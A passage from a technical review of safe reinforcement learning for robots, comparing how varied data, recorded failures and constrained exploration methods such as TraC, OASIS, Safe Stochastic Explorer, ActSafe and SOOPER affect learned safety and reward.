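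Quessy and colleagues describe the skill-based collector as unsupervised because nobody has to demonstrate the task or program a route. But the designer still has to know where the goal is and what to penalise. In effect, the bonus and penalty shift the target distribution towards useful states. The balance was hard to get right. On another task, skill learning failed, which Quessy and colleagues attribute to "too much diversity".

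### Faster learning against a larger safe set

Agents that started with controller data learned faster at first, but after 50 online updates, agents that started with the more varied data had a larger safe set, and their value function covered more of the arena. Quessy and colleagues conclude that safe exploration requires a balance between diverse demonstrations and good ones.

This is plausible because a controller that follows one route provides many examples of each step along it, so the agent can quickly learn to repeat that route. Varied runs provide fewer examples of any one route but more information about the rest of the arena.

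But the evidence is thin. The comparison covers one simple task, and the claim about the size of the safe set is based on heatmaps, which show the learned safe set and value function as colours across the arena. Quessy and colleagues do not measure the diversity of any dataset, though nearest-neighbour entropy or the Vendi Score would have suited the robot's continuous positions.

Such a measure would be useful because the skill data may have been less varied than they sound. All the goal-reaching runs came from one of the four skills, so using different skills could add variety only to the runs with violations. The controllers' violations, however, may have been quite varied. In the navigation task that Wilcox and colleagues used, the violating controller started at a random point, moved in a random direction for 15 steps and then drove at the obstacle. If Quessy and colleagues used the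 same controller, their supposedly narrow dataset already contained collisions from many directions.

The source of the data changed along with its diversity. A hand-written controller and a learned skill may differ in speed, directness and smoothness, so the faster early learning could come from better demonstrations rather than less varied ones. A cleaner experiment would use hand-written controllers to collect two datasets with the same average return, one in which they pass the block only on the left and one in which they pass it on either side.

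A larger safe set is an improvement only if the added states are safe, and a neural network can wrongly include dangerous ones where its data have a gap. In an arena this simple, the robot can probably reach the goal from most positions outside the block, so the larger set may well have been more accurate. The researchers could have checked this by testing a grid of positions and counting the safe ones the set left out and the unsafe ones it included. They report no such count, nor any violation rates, which would have given indirect evidence. The same uncertainty applies to the wider value function, which helps only if its values are roughly right.

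In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) vary the size of the training dataset and check the learned safety values against the true set of failures. They also illustrate how a learned safe set can become too large. A simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data contained no examples of it entering the rectangle. When the learned model simulated a route into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe position. A safety system that relied on this prediction would treat the route as harmless.

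Their solution is to train several models to predict the next state and measure how much the models disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using separate recordings, the system treats the transition as a failure. Gaps in the data then shrink the safe set instead of enlarging it. If Quessy and colleagues had used a method like this, a larger safe set after training on varied data would have been better evidence that the data supported the larger set.

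### Later evidence from robot arms

No later study appears to repeat the comparison between controllers, skills and a mixture. The closest is *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which varied the demonstrations for a physical robot arm. The arm's policy was a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy learned by imitation.

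The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. A *safety filter* checked each action before the arm carried it out. The filter modelled the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and, if they were about to collide, changed the action by the smallest amount that would keep them apart. This protected the arm but could push it into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, where the policy no longer produced suitable actions.

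Huang and colleagues began with 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task and added 150 of one of three kinds: more ordinary runs, runs along curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way, or runs that avoided an obstacle by going above it or to either side. People recorded all of them by remote control, so the source of the data stayed the same. The table shows how often the arm completed the task without a collision in 20 trials, with the filter on, for two different models:

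| Task and model | Ordinary runs | Varied paths | Varied avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of varied data clearly helped, but the difference between them is less certain, since 0.65 and 0.75 are only two trials apart. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. When 100 avoidance runs from the sponge task replaced half of a 200-run dataset for the drawer, safe success on the drawer rose from 0.05 to 0.65, even though the remaining drawer runs were all ordinary.

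Another test kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed how many routes they took around the obstacle. Safe success rose when the demonstrations went from one route (above) to two (left and right), and rose again with three. This is good evidence that diversity in behaviours matters separately from the number of demonstrations. However, the two-route dataset left out the route above the obstacle, so part of the first increase may be due to which routes the demonstrators took rather than how many.

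Without the filter, the arm still had collisions after training on varied demonstrations. With familiar obstacles, the π0.5 model avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on varied avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, the arm had no collisions in any of these cases.

In this experiment, the safe region came from the camera's view of the obstacle, so the demonstrations could not change its size. Instead, they helped the arm finish the task after the filter diverted it. This supports the idea that broad coverage keeps an agent with a safety filter competent away from its usual route, but the experiment did not test whether varied data improve a learned safe set.

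Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings a dataset closer to the states the filtered robot visits, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are. The proof does not require the new demonstrations to be varied. Curved paths on the wrong side of the table would make the data more diverse, but they would not meet the requirement of being closer to the states the filtered robot visits.

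The later evidence on methods that learn what is unsafe from examples is more indirect. *DexDICE* (2026) compares several offline methods on 38 tasks. SafeDICE, which learns partly from unsafe demonstrations, exceeded the cost limit on 20 of those tasks. *DexDICE* attributes this to the unsafe demonstrations covering too little of the unsafe region, which left gaps for the policy to exploit. But the comparison did not vary that coverage, so other differences between the methods could also have contributed.

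## Does a safe learner need examples of failure?

An agent trained on data without constraint violations may learn that nothing is dangerous, but an agent that imitates its data may copy any violations in it. Existing work therefore differs on whether to include violations. In each of Quessy and colleagues' datasets, half the runs violated the constraint, and Recovery RL needs recorded violations before it starts. SAVED uses only demonstrations that broke no constraints.

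### Predicting cost from safe data alone

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) varies the share of unsafe data in the training set of an agent that predicts safety cost. The agent learns a *world model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a proposed action and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, so errors in the predicted cost affect what it learns. After offline training, the agent continues learning online.

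In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and vases. The safe data came from a policy trained to limit cost, and the unsafe data from one trained only to maximise reward. Cao and colleagues kept the dataset at 600 trajectories and compared five ratios of safe to unsafe data, from all safe to all unsafe. They trained each agent offline for a million steps and online for another 800,000. In a further test, they added trajectories from a random policy. They report the results as learning curves, which show this pattern:

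| Training data | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | High | High |
| All unsafe | Low | Low |
| Intermediate mixture | Fairly high | About zero |
| Safe and random | – | Lower than with safe data alone |
| Unsafe and random | Higher than with unsafe data alone | – |

The agent trained only on safe data was dangerous. If every recorded step has a cost of 0, a model that always predicts 0 fits the data perfectly, so the policy has no reason to avoid a hazard between it and the goal. When trained only on unsafe data, the world model generated so many unsafe states that the agent became too cautious to complete the task.

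Simple imitation would have produced the opposite result, because the unsafe policy tended to earn higher returns than the safe one. The effect also lasted into online training, which the agent trained on safe data began aggressively, while the one trained on unsafe data began cautiously. The choice of dataset still affected their final performance.

Random data probably helped because they supplied what each one-sided dataset lacked. A robot driving at random makes many harmless movements but sometimes hits a hazard, which would give the world model some examples of failure. The benefit of adding random data to safe data is therefore not evidence that an agent can learn to be safe without such examples.

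The experiment covered one task and one algorithm. Changing the ratio changed the routes and speeds in the data as well as the number of violations, because the two policies drove differently. Cao and colleagues nevertheless list the need for a large, balanced dataset as a limitation of their method, since collecting unsafe data may be unacceptable in the applications that most need safety. In 50 of the 200 trajectories they recorded on a physical robot arm, the arm touched an obstacle.

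### Imitating unsafe actions

The evidence for leaving failures out comes from methods that learn a *prior over actions*, a model of which actions are likely to be useful in a given state. One such method, PARROT, trains a network to convert random numbers into actions, so that the recorded actions are likely outputs. On a new task, the agent chooses the numbers and the network converts them into actions. This speeds up learning because most choices produce sensible actions, such as reaching towards an object.

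In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) tested PARROT on simulated tasks modelled on the game Operation, in which a robot arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. They trained it once on only the safe actions from successful runs, and once on both the safe and unsafe actions from those runs. Adding the unsafe actions reduced success and increased violations. PARROT has no way to mark an action as bad, so training makes every action in its data more likely.

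Behaviour cloning has the same weakness. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, compared cloning on full datasets with cloning on safe trajectories alone, across 38 tasks in three groups of simulated environments. In the table, a cost of 1 is the permitted limit, and the last column gives the results of their own method, TraC:

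| Environments | Cloning all data: reward, cost | Cloning safe data: reward, cost | TraC: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (robots) | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.92 |
| BulletGym (robots) | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.42, 2.06 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Cloning all the data led to two to three times the permitted cost. Removing the unsafe trajectories brought the average cost below the limit in every group but reduced the reward, by more than half in the driving tasks. Some of that drop may come from having less data, because Gong and colleagues did not replace the trajectories they removed.

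### Failures as negative examples

A learner can also use failures as examples of what to avoid. Slack and colleagues argue that training PARROT on safe data alone is itself risky. Such training raises the probability of safe actions but does nothing specific to lower the probability of unsafe ones, and they found that PARROT gave high probability to unsafe actions it had never seen. Their method, SAFER, instead maximises

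$$\log p(a \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$$

along with a term that keeps training stable. The first part makes recorded safe actions more likely and the second makes recorded unsafe actions less likely, with a weight λ. The *safety variable* c summarises recent camera images, which may show obstacles that are now out of view.

Slack and colleagues compared SAFER with PARROT and with a version of PARROT that had the safety variable but no negative examples. They trained an agent with each prior for 50,000 steps on six tasks. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

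| Prior | Unsafe examples | Success rate | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARROT | None | 15.8% | 1,757 |
| PARROT with safety variable | None | 12.7% | 3,080 |
| SAFER | Used as negatives | 60.6% | 473 |

The last two rows differ mainly in whether the prior was trained on unsafe examples. SAFER also restricted the agent to a range of choices in which at most 15% of recorded actions were unsafe, which may explain part of its advantage. Unsafe examples alone were not enough, since SAFER's success rate stayed below 10% on the two tasks where Slack and colleagues removed the safety variable.

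The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a learner trained to push down the probabilities of bad actions can keep improving its score by making one of them ever less likely, while neglecting everything else. Slack and colleagues freeze the negative term if it starts to diverge. Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the task into classification.

TraC first divides the dataset into two groups. The desirable group contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards. The undesirable group contains all the unsafe trajectories and can also include the safe ones with the lowest rewards. TraC then clones the whole dataset to get a reference policy, π_ref, and gives each trajectory τ the score

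$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where α is a scaling factor. The score is positive if the new policy makes the recorded actions more likely overall than the reference policy does. A sigmoid function converts it into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the labels.

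For example, suppose a trajectory has three actions and α and γ are both 1. If the new policy makes each action twice as likely as the reference policy, the score is 3 log 2 and the probability is 8/9. If it makes each action half as likely, the probability is 1/9. Lowering the probability from 1/9 to zero would improve the training loss only slightly, so one bad trajectory cannot dominate training.

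Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on each group separately in three tasks. With only undesirable trajectories, the policy usually earned very little reward and in one task had a very high cost. An agent that learns only which actions to avoid doesn't learn what to do instead, and the alternatives may be worse. With only desirable trajectories, the policy earned high rewards at fairly low cost, but training on both groups gave the best results.

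Cloning the full dataset first also mattered. Without this step, the average reward in BulletGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Imitating data that include failures therefore need not be harmful if later training teaches the policy which behaviour to avoid.

### Tempting and conservative datasets

Many offline algorithms estimate values and costs but also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the balance of the dataset affects them in both ways. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe unbalanced datasets by comparing the behaviour policy with the best policy that stays within the cost limit:

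- A *tempting* dataset comes from a policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy. Such a policy must exceed the cost limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy.
- A *conservative* dataset comes from a policy with both lower reward and lower cost than the best safe policy.
- A *hybrid* dataset, in their experiments, has few trajectories with medium reward and medium cost.

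An agent that stays close to tempting data tends to break the constraint, and one that stays close to conservative data tends to perform poorly. In FOSP, by contrast, safe data led to reckless behaviour and unsafe data led to caution. The results probably differ because FOSP's policy depended heavily on predicted costs, whereas the algorithms Yao and colleagues discuss tend to stay close to the recorded actions.

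Yao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the difference in expected cost between the learned policy and the best safe one:

$$|V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{*}| \le \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(D_{\text{states}} + D_{\text{actions}})$$

C_max is the highest cost of a single step. D_states measures how far the states in the dataset differ from those the best safe policy visits, and D_actions measures how far the learned policy's actions differ from the best safe policy's. Both range from 0 to 1. The bound shows why a mismatched dataset can be harmful, but it is loose. No policy's discounted cost can exceed C_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the two distances sum to less than one half. The proof also assumes that the states the learned policy visits lie between those in the dataset and those the best safe policy visits.

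One remedy is to give safe, rewarding trajectories more weight during training. This worked when the dataset covered the full range of rewards and costs but did not work well on tempting data, because reweighting cannot add trajectories missing from the dataset.

OASIS instead generates the missing data with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps:

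1. Train the diffusion model on short sequences of states from the original dataset, labelled with their total reward and cost.
2. Take a recorded state as the start of a new sequence and fill the rest with noise.
3. Ask for a high reward and a cost within the limit, and let the model remove the noise.
4. Use other learned models to infer the action between each pair of states and to label its reward and cost.
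5. Train an ordinary safe offline algorithm on the generated data.

The algorithm in step 5 is BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ with an adjustable penalty for cost. The table compares its results on the original tempting datasets and on the data OASIS generated from them. The cost limit is again 1.

| Task | Original data: reward, cost | Generated data: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.51, 1.96 | 0.28, 0.79 |
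| Car, running | 0.96, 2.31 | 0.85, 0.02 |
| Drone, running | 0.76, 5.19 | 0.13, 0.79 |
| Ball, circling | 0.76, 2.62 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| Car, circling | 0.79, 3.25 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Drone, circling | 0.88, 3.90 | 0.60, 0.25 |

OASIS was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within the limit on all six tasks. Doing so sacrificed almost no reward for the circling car but most of the reward for the running drone. The averages come from three seeds, and the standard deviation of the cost for the circling car was 0.59, so some individual agents may have exceeded the limit.

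Generated data helped only when it matched the reward and cost that Yao and colleagues requested. A simpler type of generator produced nearly the same data whatever they requested, and BCQ-Lag trained on that data exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks.

In OASIS, the original failures still help the diffusion model learn how the robot moves and the cost model learn where the limits are, but the policy trains on data that contain far fewer failures. A cost model trained only on safe data would have the same problem as FOSP's world model and could label a dangerous generated sequence as safe.

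### Learning from a few bad examples without cost labels

SAFER, TraC and OASIS all need someone to record the cost of past behaviour. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) considers a case where neither costs nor rewards are available. The agent has a few trajectories that people have labelled as bad, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and a much larger set with mixed levels of safety. Both sets show the task done well.

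OSIL trains a cost model to give bad trajectories a higher total cost than mixed ones. If C is the predicted total, the model's probability that a bad trajectory τ_N is worse than a mixed trajectory τ_U is

$$p = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

With predicted costs of 3 and 1, p is about 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. This target is sometimes wrong, because some mixed trajectories are as dangerous as the bad ones, but the bad trajectories have a higher average cost. The policy then imitates the mixed data while a penalty steers it away from actions with high predicted long-term cost.

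On six simulated tasks, plain cloning of the mixed data earned high rewards but also reproduced the data's high costs. OSIL kept rewards high and reduced costs to about the level of an agent trained with the true reward and cost labels. It also outperformed SafeDICE, which assumes the mixed data contain only clearly safe and clearly unsafe behaviour. SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning on most tasks.

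Burnwal and colleagues then tested one task with 5, 10, 20 or 50 bad trajectories. Performance gradually worsened as the number fell, which they attribute to poorer coverage of bad behaviour. That is plausible, but the test changed the number of examples and not their variety. An agent might learn less from fifty recordings of drivers running the same red light than from ten recordings of different offences.

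### Failures that never happen

An agent can sometimes learn about danger without anyone causing a real accident. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate imaginary trajectories and ask a person to judge them. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment behaves. It then searches for trajectories τ that maximise

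$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the model's estimate of how realistic the trajectory is, and J measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which produces a different type of trajectory:

- trajectories on which several reward models disagree
- trajectories with high predicted reward, which can reveal behaviour that the model wrongly considers good
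- trajectories with low predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- trajectories unlike those already labelled, which make the training data more diverse

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models learn from the labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after these cycles are finished. A low value of the weight λ can produce trajectories that make no sense to the person, while a high value rules out the unusual situations that would be most informative.

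In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The earlier methods compared with it learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A program labelled the trajectories in these tests, so the results do not show how reliably people would judge the same trajectories.

Collecting data for ReQueST also carried some risk, because Reddy and colleagues trained the environment model on random trajectories, which could include real violations. They suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, but the model would then have to simulate dangerous situations without having been trained on anything similar. Its predictions could then be wrong, as in the simulated car that Seo and colleagues studied, where the model predicted a sudden jump to safety instead of a collision.

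Zhou and colleagues (2021) use simulated data to estimate a safe region before a real system starts learning. A simulated crash does no damage, so the data can cover both sides of the region's boundary, including failures, but the estimate can only be as accurate as the simulator.

Safe-Support Q-Learning (2026) instead avoids training on failures by learning only from data inside the safe set. The learner cannot tell from this data where the safe set ends, so it must get that information from another source.

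### Which learners benefit?

The case for including failures is strongest for learners that must predict cost from data. They need examples of both safe and unsafe outcomes, preferably in similar situations, to learn what separates a safe approach from a collision. They may not need many failures, since Recovery RL's gripper did well with a dataset that probably contained only about 18 unsafe states. A designer who can already identify every unsafe state, as SAVED requires, has much less need for recorded violations.

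Failures harm learners that only imitate, unless the method marks them as failures. Removing them is the simplest solution, but results from SAFER and TraC suggest that this discards useful information when labels are available. A developer with unlabelled data and a plain cloning algorithm has good reason to keep failures out of the training set.

Learners that stay close to their data fall between these cases. BCQ-Lag estimates cost, so it can learn from violations, but too many violations bias its policy towards unsafe behaviour. Hashimoto and colleagues' probabilistic safe set can work without recorded failures because gaps in the data make the set smaller.

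None of these experiments varied the kinds of failure while holding the number of failures fixed. They show that the proportion of failures and how a learner uses them both matter, but not how much a learner gains from seeing many different ways to fail.

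## How can varied data be gathered without breaking safety constraints?

Unfamiliar states would make an agent's data more varied, but they may also be dangerous. Safe exploration methods therefore start from something the agent already has, such as a simulator or a cautious policy, and expand the set of states it visits from there.

### Maximising variety under a cost limit

The problem has the same form as a constrained decision process, with a measure of variety in place of the return. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use the entropy of the state-action distribution ρ that a policy π produces:

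$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\rho_\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

Here c is the cost of a step and d is the limit on the average cost, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose the point robot's arena has five regions, each step in one of them costs 1, and the robot can divide its time freely among the regions. Without a cost limit, the best policy spends 20% of its time in each region, so the exponential of the entropy is 5. With a limit of 0, the robot must avoid the costly region, and the figure falls to 4. With a limit of 0.05, it can spend 5% of its time there and 23.75% in each of the others, which gives about 4.55. The limit of 0.05 therefore recovers more than half of the variety lost under a complete ban.

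As in state-marginal matching, the benefit of visiting a state depends on how often the policy already goes there, so the ordinary Bellman update cannot solve this problem. Wolf and colleagues use the visit frequencies in each batch of runs to set temporary rewards, with a penalty for costly state-action pairs if the average cost is over the limit. The agent adjusts its policy to these rewards, then repeats the process with new runs. Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes close to the highest possible entropy while nearly meeting the limit. In a grid world, 92% of policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for an earlier method that kept oscillating around the limit.

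However, the penalty applies only once a policy is over the limit, so the agent can break the constraint while it is learning. Safe exploration requires every policy the agent runs, from the first episode onwards, to have an expected cost no higher than the limit d.

Many methods designed to meet this condition maximise *information gain* instead of entropy. They usually approximate it by how uncertain the agent's model is about the transitions a policy will produce. On an empty floor where the robot moves the same way everywhere, maximising entropy still favours visiting every corner, but the model's uncertainty falls once it has learned how the robot moves.

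### A guide trained where violations are harmless

If a simulator or laboratory is available, an agent can learn to explore there before it starts the real task. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, call such an agent the *guide*. The guide does not know what the real task will be. Its reward is the distance it moves at each step, with a bonus for random actions, and it has a limit on expected cost. A second policy, the *student*, then learns the real task with the guide's help:

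1. The student controls the robot at the start of each episode.
2. If the robot takes an unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The student trains on the data from both policies, with an extra reward for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose.

The student's reward is r + β log π_guide(a|s). The weight β adjusts to the student's safety cost, so the student imitates the guide closely at first and less closely as it becomes safer.

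Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks with ten random seeds. It kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Only one of the other methods did the same, and it relied on an expert that already knew the task. The agent did not stay safe when it started with a policy that had learned to explore safely and then trained that policy directly on the new task.

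Both policies contributed useful data. When only the student collected data, it broke the constraint early in training. When only the guide collected data, exploration was safe, but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. The variety of the guide's behaviour also mattered. A guide trained only to act randomly was safe but stayed in a small area, and its student needed more interactions to perform well than a student whose guide was rewarded for moving.

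Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets the limit in the simulator will also meet it on the real task if the actions are the same, the real limit is no stricter and the costs behave the same way. The proof does not cover the student. The guide takes over only after an unsafe step, so the method suits tasks that tolerate a few such steps per episode but would not protect a robot that a single collision could ruin.

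### Expanding a safe set

Without a simulator, an agent can start in a small region that it knows to be safe and expand that region. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) requires the agent to have a policy for returning whenever it sets out. In one of its grid worlds, the exploration bonuses were much higher in the east, but the agent never went there when it had to be certain of safety, and did so only when the requirement was slightly weaker.

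Later methods use measurements of danger to decide how far the agent can go. Let q(x) be the danger of state x, with any value above q_max counting as unsafe. The measurements give a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the danger of each state. The agent also needs to know L, the most that danger can change per unit of distance. It can then extend the region from any state z that it already knows to be safe:

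$$\text{pessimistic set: } u(z) + L\,d(x,z) \le q_{\max}, \qquad \text{optimistic set: } l(z) + L\,d(x,z) \le q_{\max}$$

where d(x, z) is the distance between the two states. The agent treats states in the *pessimistic set* as safe. States that are only in the *optimistic set* might turn out to be safe, so they are worth learning about.

Suppose the danger threshold is 4, danger changes by at most 2 per metre, and the danger at the edge of the known region is between 1 and 3. The pessimistic set, calculated from the upper bound, extends (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 metres beyond the edge. The optimistic set, calculated from the lower bound, extends (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 metres. If the robot takes a new measurement without leaving the pessimistic set and narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2, the pessimistic set then extends 1 metre beyond the edge and the optimistic set 1.25 metres.

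*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves by induction that this kind of expansion is safe. The starting set is safe by assumption. Each new state is more dangerous than a state already in the set by at most L times the distance between them, so it is safe too. The proof works as long as all the bounds are correct, which holds with a chosen probability such as 95%.

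The agent must also decide where to measure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) directs the agent to *expanders*, which are states in the pessimistic set where a favourable measurement could add new states to that set. The agent goes to the expander with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds. This gives the data a particular kind of variety, since the agent avoids repeating measurements in the interior that could not enlarge the set.

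### Safe Stochastic Explorer

The expansion rule alone does not ensure that the agent can get back. A rover might enter a safe hollow with sides too slippery to climb, or skid into a crater on its way to a safe state. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, handle random movement by checking every possible outcome of an action. They assume that the agent knows the probabilities of these outcomes but not which states are dangerous. The method repeats these steps:

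1. Estimate danger with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, and use the bounds to expand the pessimistic and optimistic sets.
2. Remove any state from which the agent could not return to the previous safe set, allowing for random deviations along the way.
3. Remove any state that the agent could not approach without risking a move outside the remaining states.
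4. Among the states that are only in the optimistic set, find those that look most useful for reaching the goal.
5. Travel to a pessimistically safe state where a measurement could show whether those states are safe, take the measurement and start again.

Because the fourth step favours states near the goal, the agent learns less about the rest of the environment than an agent that explores every boundary. This saves time on a single task but may leave gaps in the data for later tasks.

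Shinde and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that ignored random movement when building its safe set. They modified the earlier method to check its intended next state. The first two tests used a ground robot on eight maps with hazards such as craters. In the grid version, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. In the third test, a simulated arm had to push between bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far.

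| Simulated test | Runs | Success, earlier method → Safe Stochastic Explorer | Violations, earlier method → Safe Stochastic Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, grid | 80 | 35% → 100% | 65% → 0% |
| Ground robot, continuous positions | 425 | 42% → 70% | 50% → 7% |
| Arm among bottles | 55 | 36% → 76% | 51% → 0% |

With continuous positions, the method no longer checks that the robot can return, because that would require tracking complicated sets of states. In about 23% of those runs, the robot neither reached the goal nor broke the constraint. Letting the robot accept narrower safety margins whenever it got stuck raised success to 88% and violations to 10%. In the bottle test, assuming less randomness in the arm's movements had a similar effect, with 82% success and 4% violations.

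Shinde and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a physical arm with a spatula, which had to get past crisp tubes weighted with rocks and foam. In the two arrangements tested, the arm reached the goal without tipping a tube beyond the limit, while an arm that moved straight towards the goal knocked tubes over. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but two arrangements are too few to give much idea of how often it would fail.

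### ActSafe

It is hard to keep track of safe states for a robot with many joints or a camera, so some methods judge whole policies instead. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present a method that learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and records how uncertain the model is about each state-action pair. Many versions of the environment are consistent with the data at any point. ActSafe considers a policy safe only if its expected cost is within the limit in all of these plausible models. It then solves

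$$\max_{\pi,\, f \in \mathcal M}\; \mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal M} J_c(\pi,f') \le d$$

where 𝓜 is the set of plausible models, σ is the uncertainty about the next state, and J_c is the expected cost of an episode.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has three candidate policies:

| Policy | Cost across plausible models | Total uncertainty |
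|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 to 9 | 5 |
| C | 1 to 15 | 12 |

Policy C would provide the most information, but it might break the limit, so the agent runs B. The new data rule out some of the models, perhaps including those in which C exceeds the limit of 10. If so, the agent can run C in a later episode. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task reward.

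In two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety constraint. On the pendulum, its trajectories covered the permitted part of the state space well. A version of ActSafe that relied on its average model broke the constraint, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward than either of them.

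ActSafe also had far fewer violations than other methods on simulated navigation from camera images. But the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a neural network with random initial weights could not predict which policies were safe. These steps made up less than 5% of the total data, but collecting them on a real robot would still require a controlled setting or some other protection.

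### Exploring from a safe policy

ActSafe can perform badly on the task while it explores, and much of what it learns may be irrelevant to the task. Its successor SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, published in January 2026, combines exploration with the task. SOOPER needs a cautious policy, the *prior*, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior:

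$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The agent takes an action if the discounted cost so far plus the action's estimated discounted future cost is below the limit. Otherwise, the prior takes control. For example, with a limit of 10 and a discounted cost so far of 6, an action with an estimated future cost of 3 would be allowed, but one with an estimate of 5 would not. Unlike Yang and colleagues' guide, the prior can therefore take over before anything unsafe happens.

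The agent trains in its own learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned, which encourages it to find safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for uncertain transitions also keeps it exploring. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks.

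In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior in an environment that responded differently from the one where learning continued. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and its reward matched or beat that of every other method that also stayed within the limit. It also learned on a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car's final reward was about twice the prior's, and its average cost stayed within the limit during training.

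Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, avoid the need to choose the size of an exploration bonus. Their method draws a finite number of plausible models and solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,f^m) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \text{ for every sampled model } f^m, \quad J_\sigma(\pi,\mu) \ge d_\sigma$$

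J_r is the expected reward under the average model μ, and J_σ is the total uncertainty along the policy's route. The margin Δ_ζ allows for the small error that even the best sampled model will have. The last constraint sets a minimum amount of new information for each episode. If the most rewarding safe policy already provides that much, the agent follows it. If no safe policy can meet the minimum, the agent stops exploring.

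On the pendulum and cart tasks, the method came close to the best possible reward without breaking the constraint in any of five repetitions. Applying the constraint only to the average model led to violations on both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only on exploration.

Vignola and colleagues trained a neural-network version offline on recordings of the real car, then tested it on a similar race car. Over three repetitions, it received more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could stay within the limit and still collide.

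The race-car tests are good evidence that a robot can improve on a cautious policy under a cost limit. They measured reward and cost but not the diversity of the data, so they do not show how much more varied the robot's experience became.

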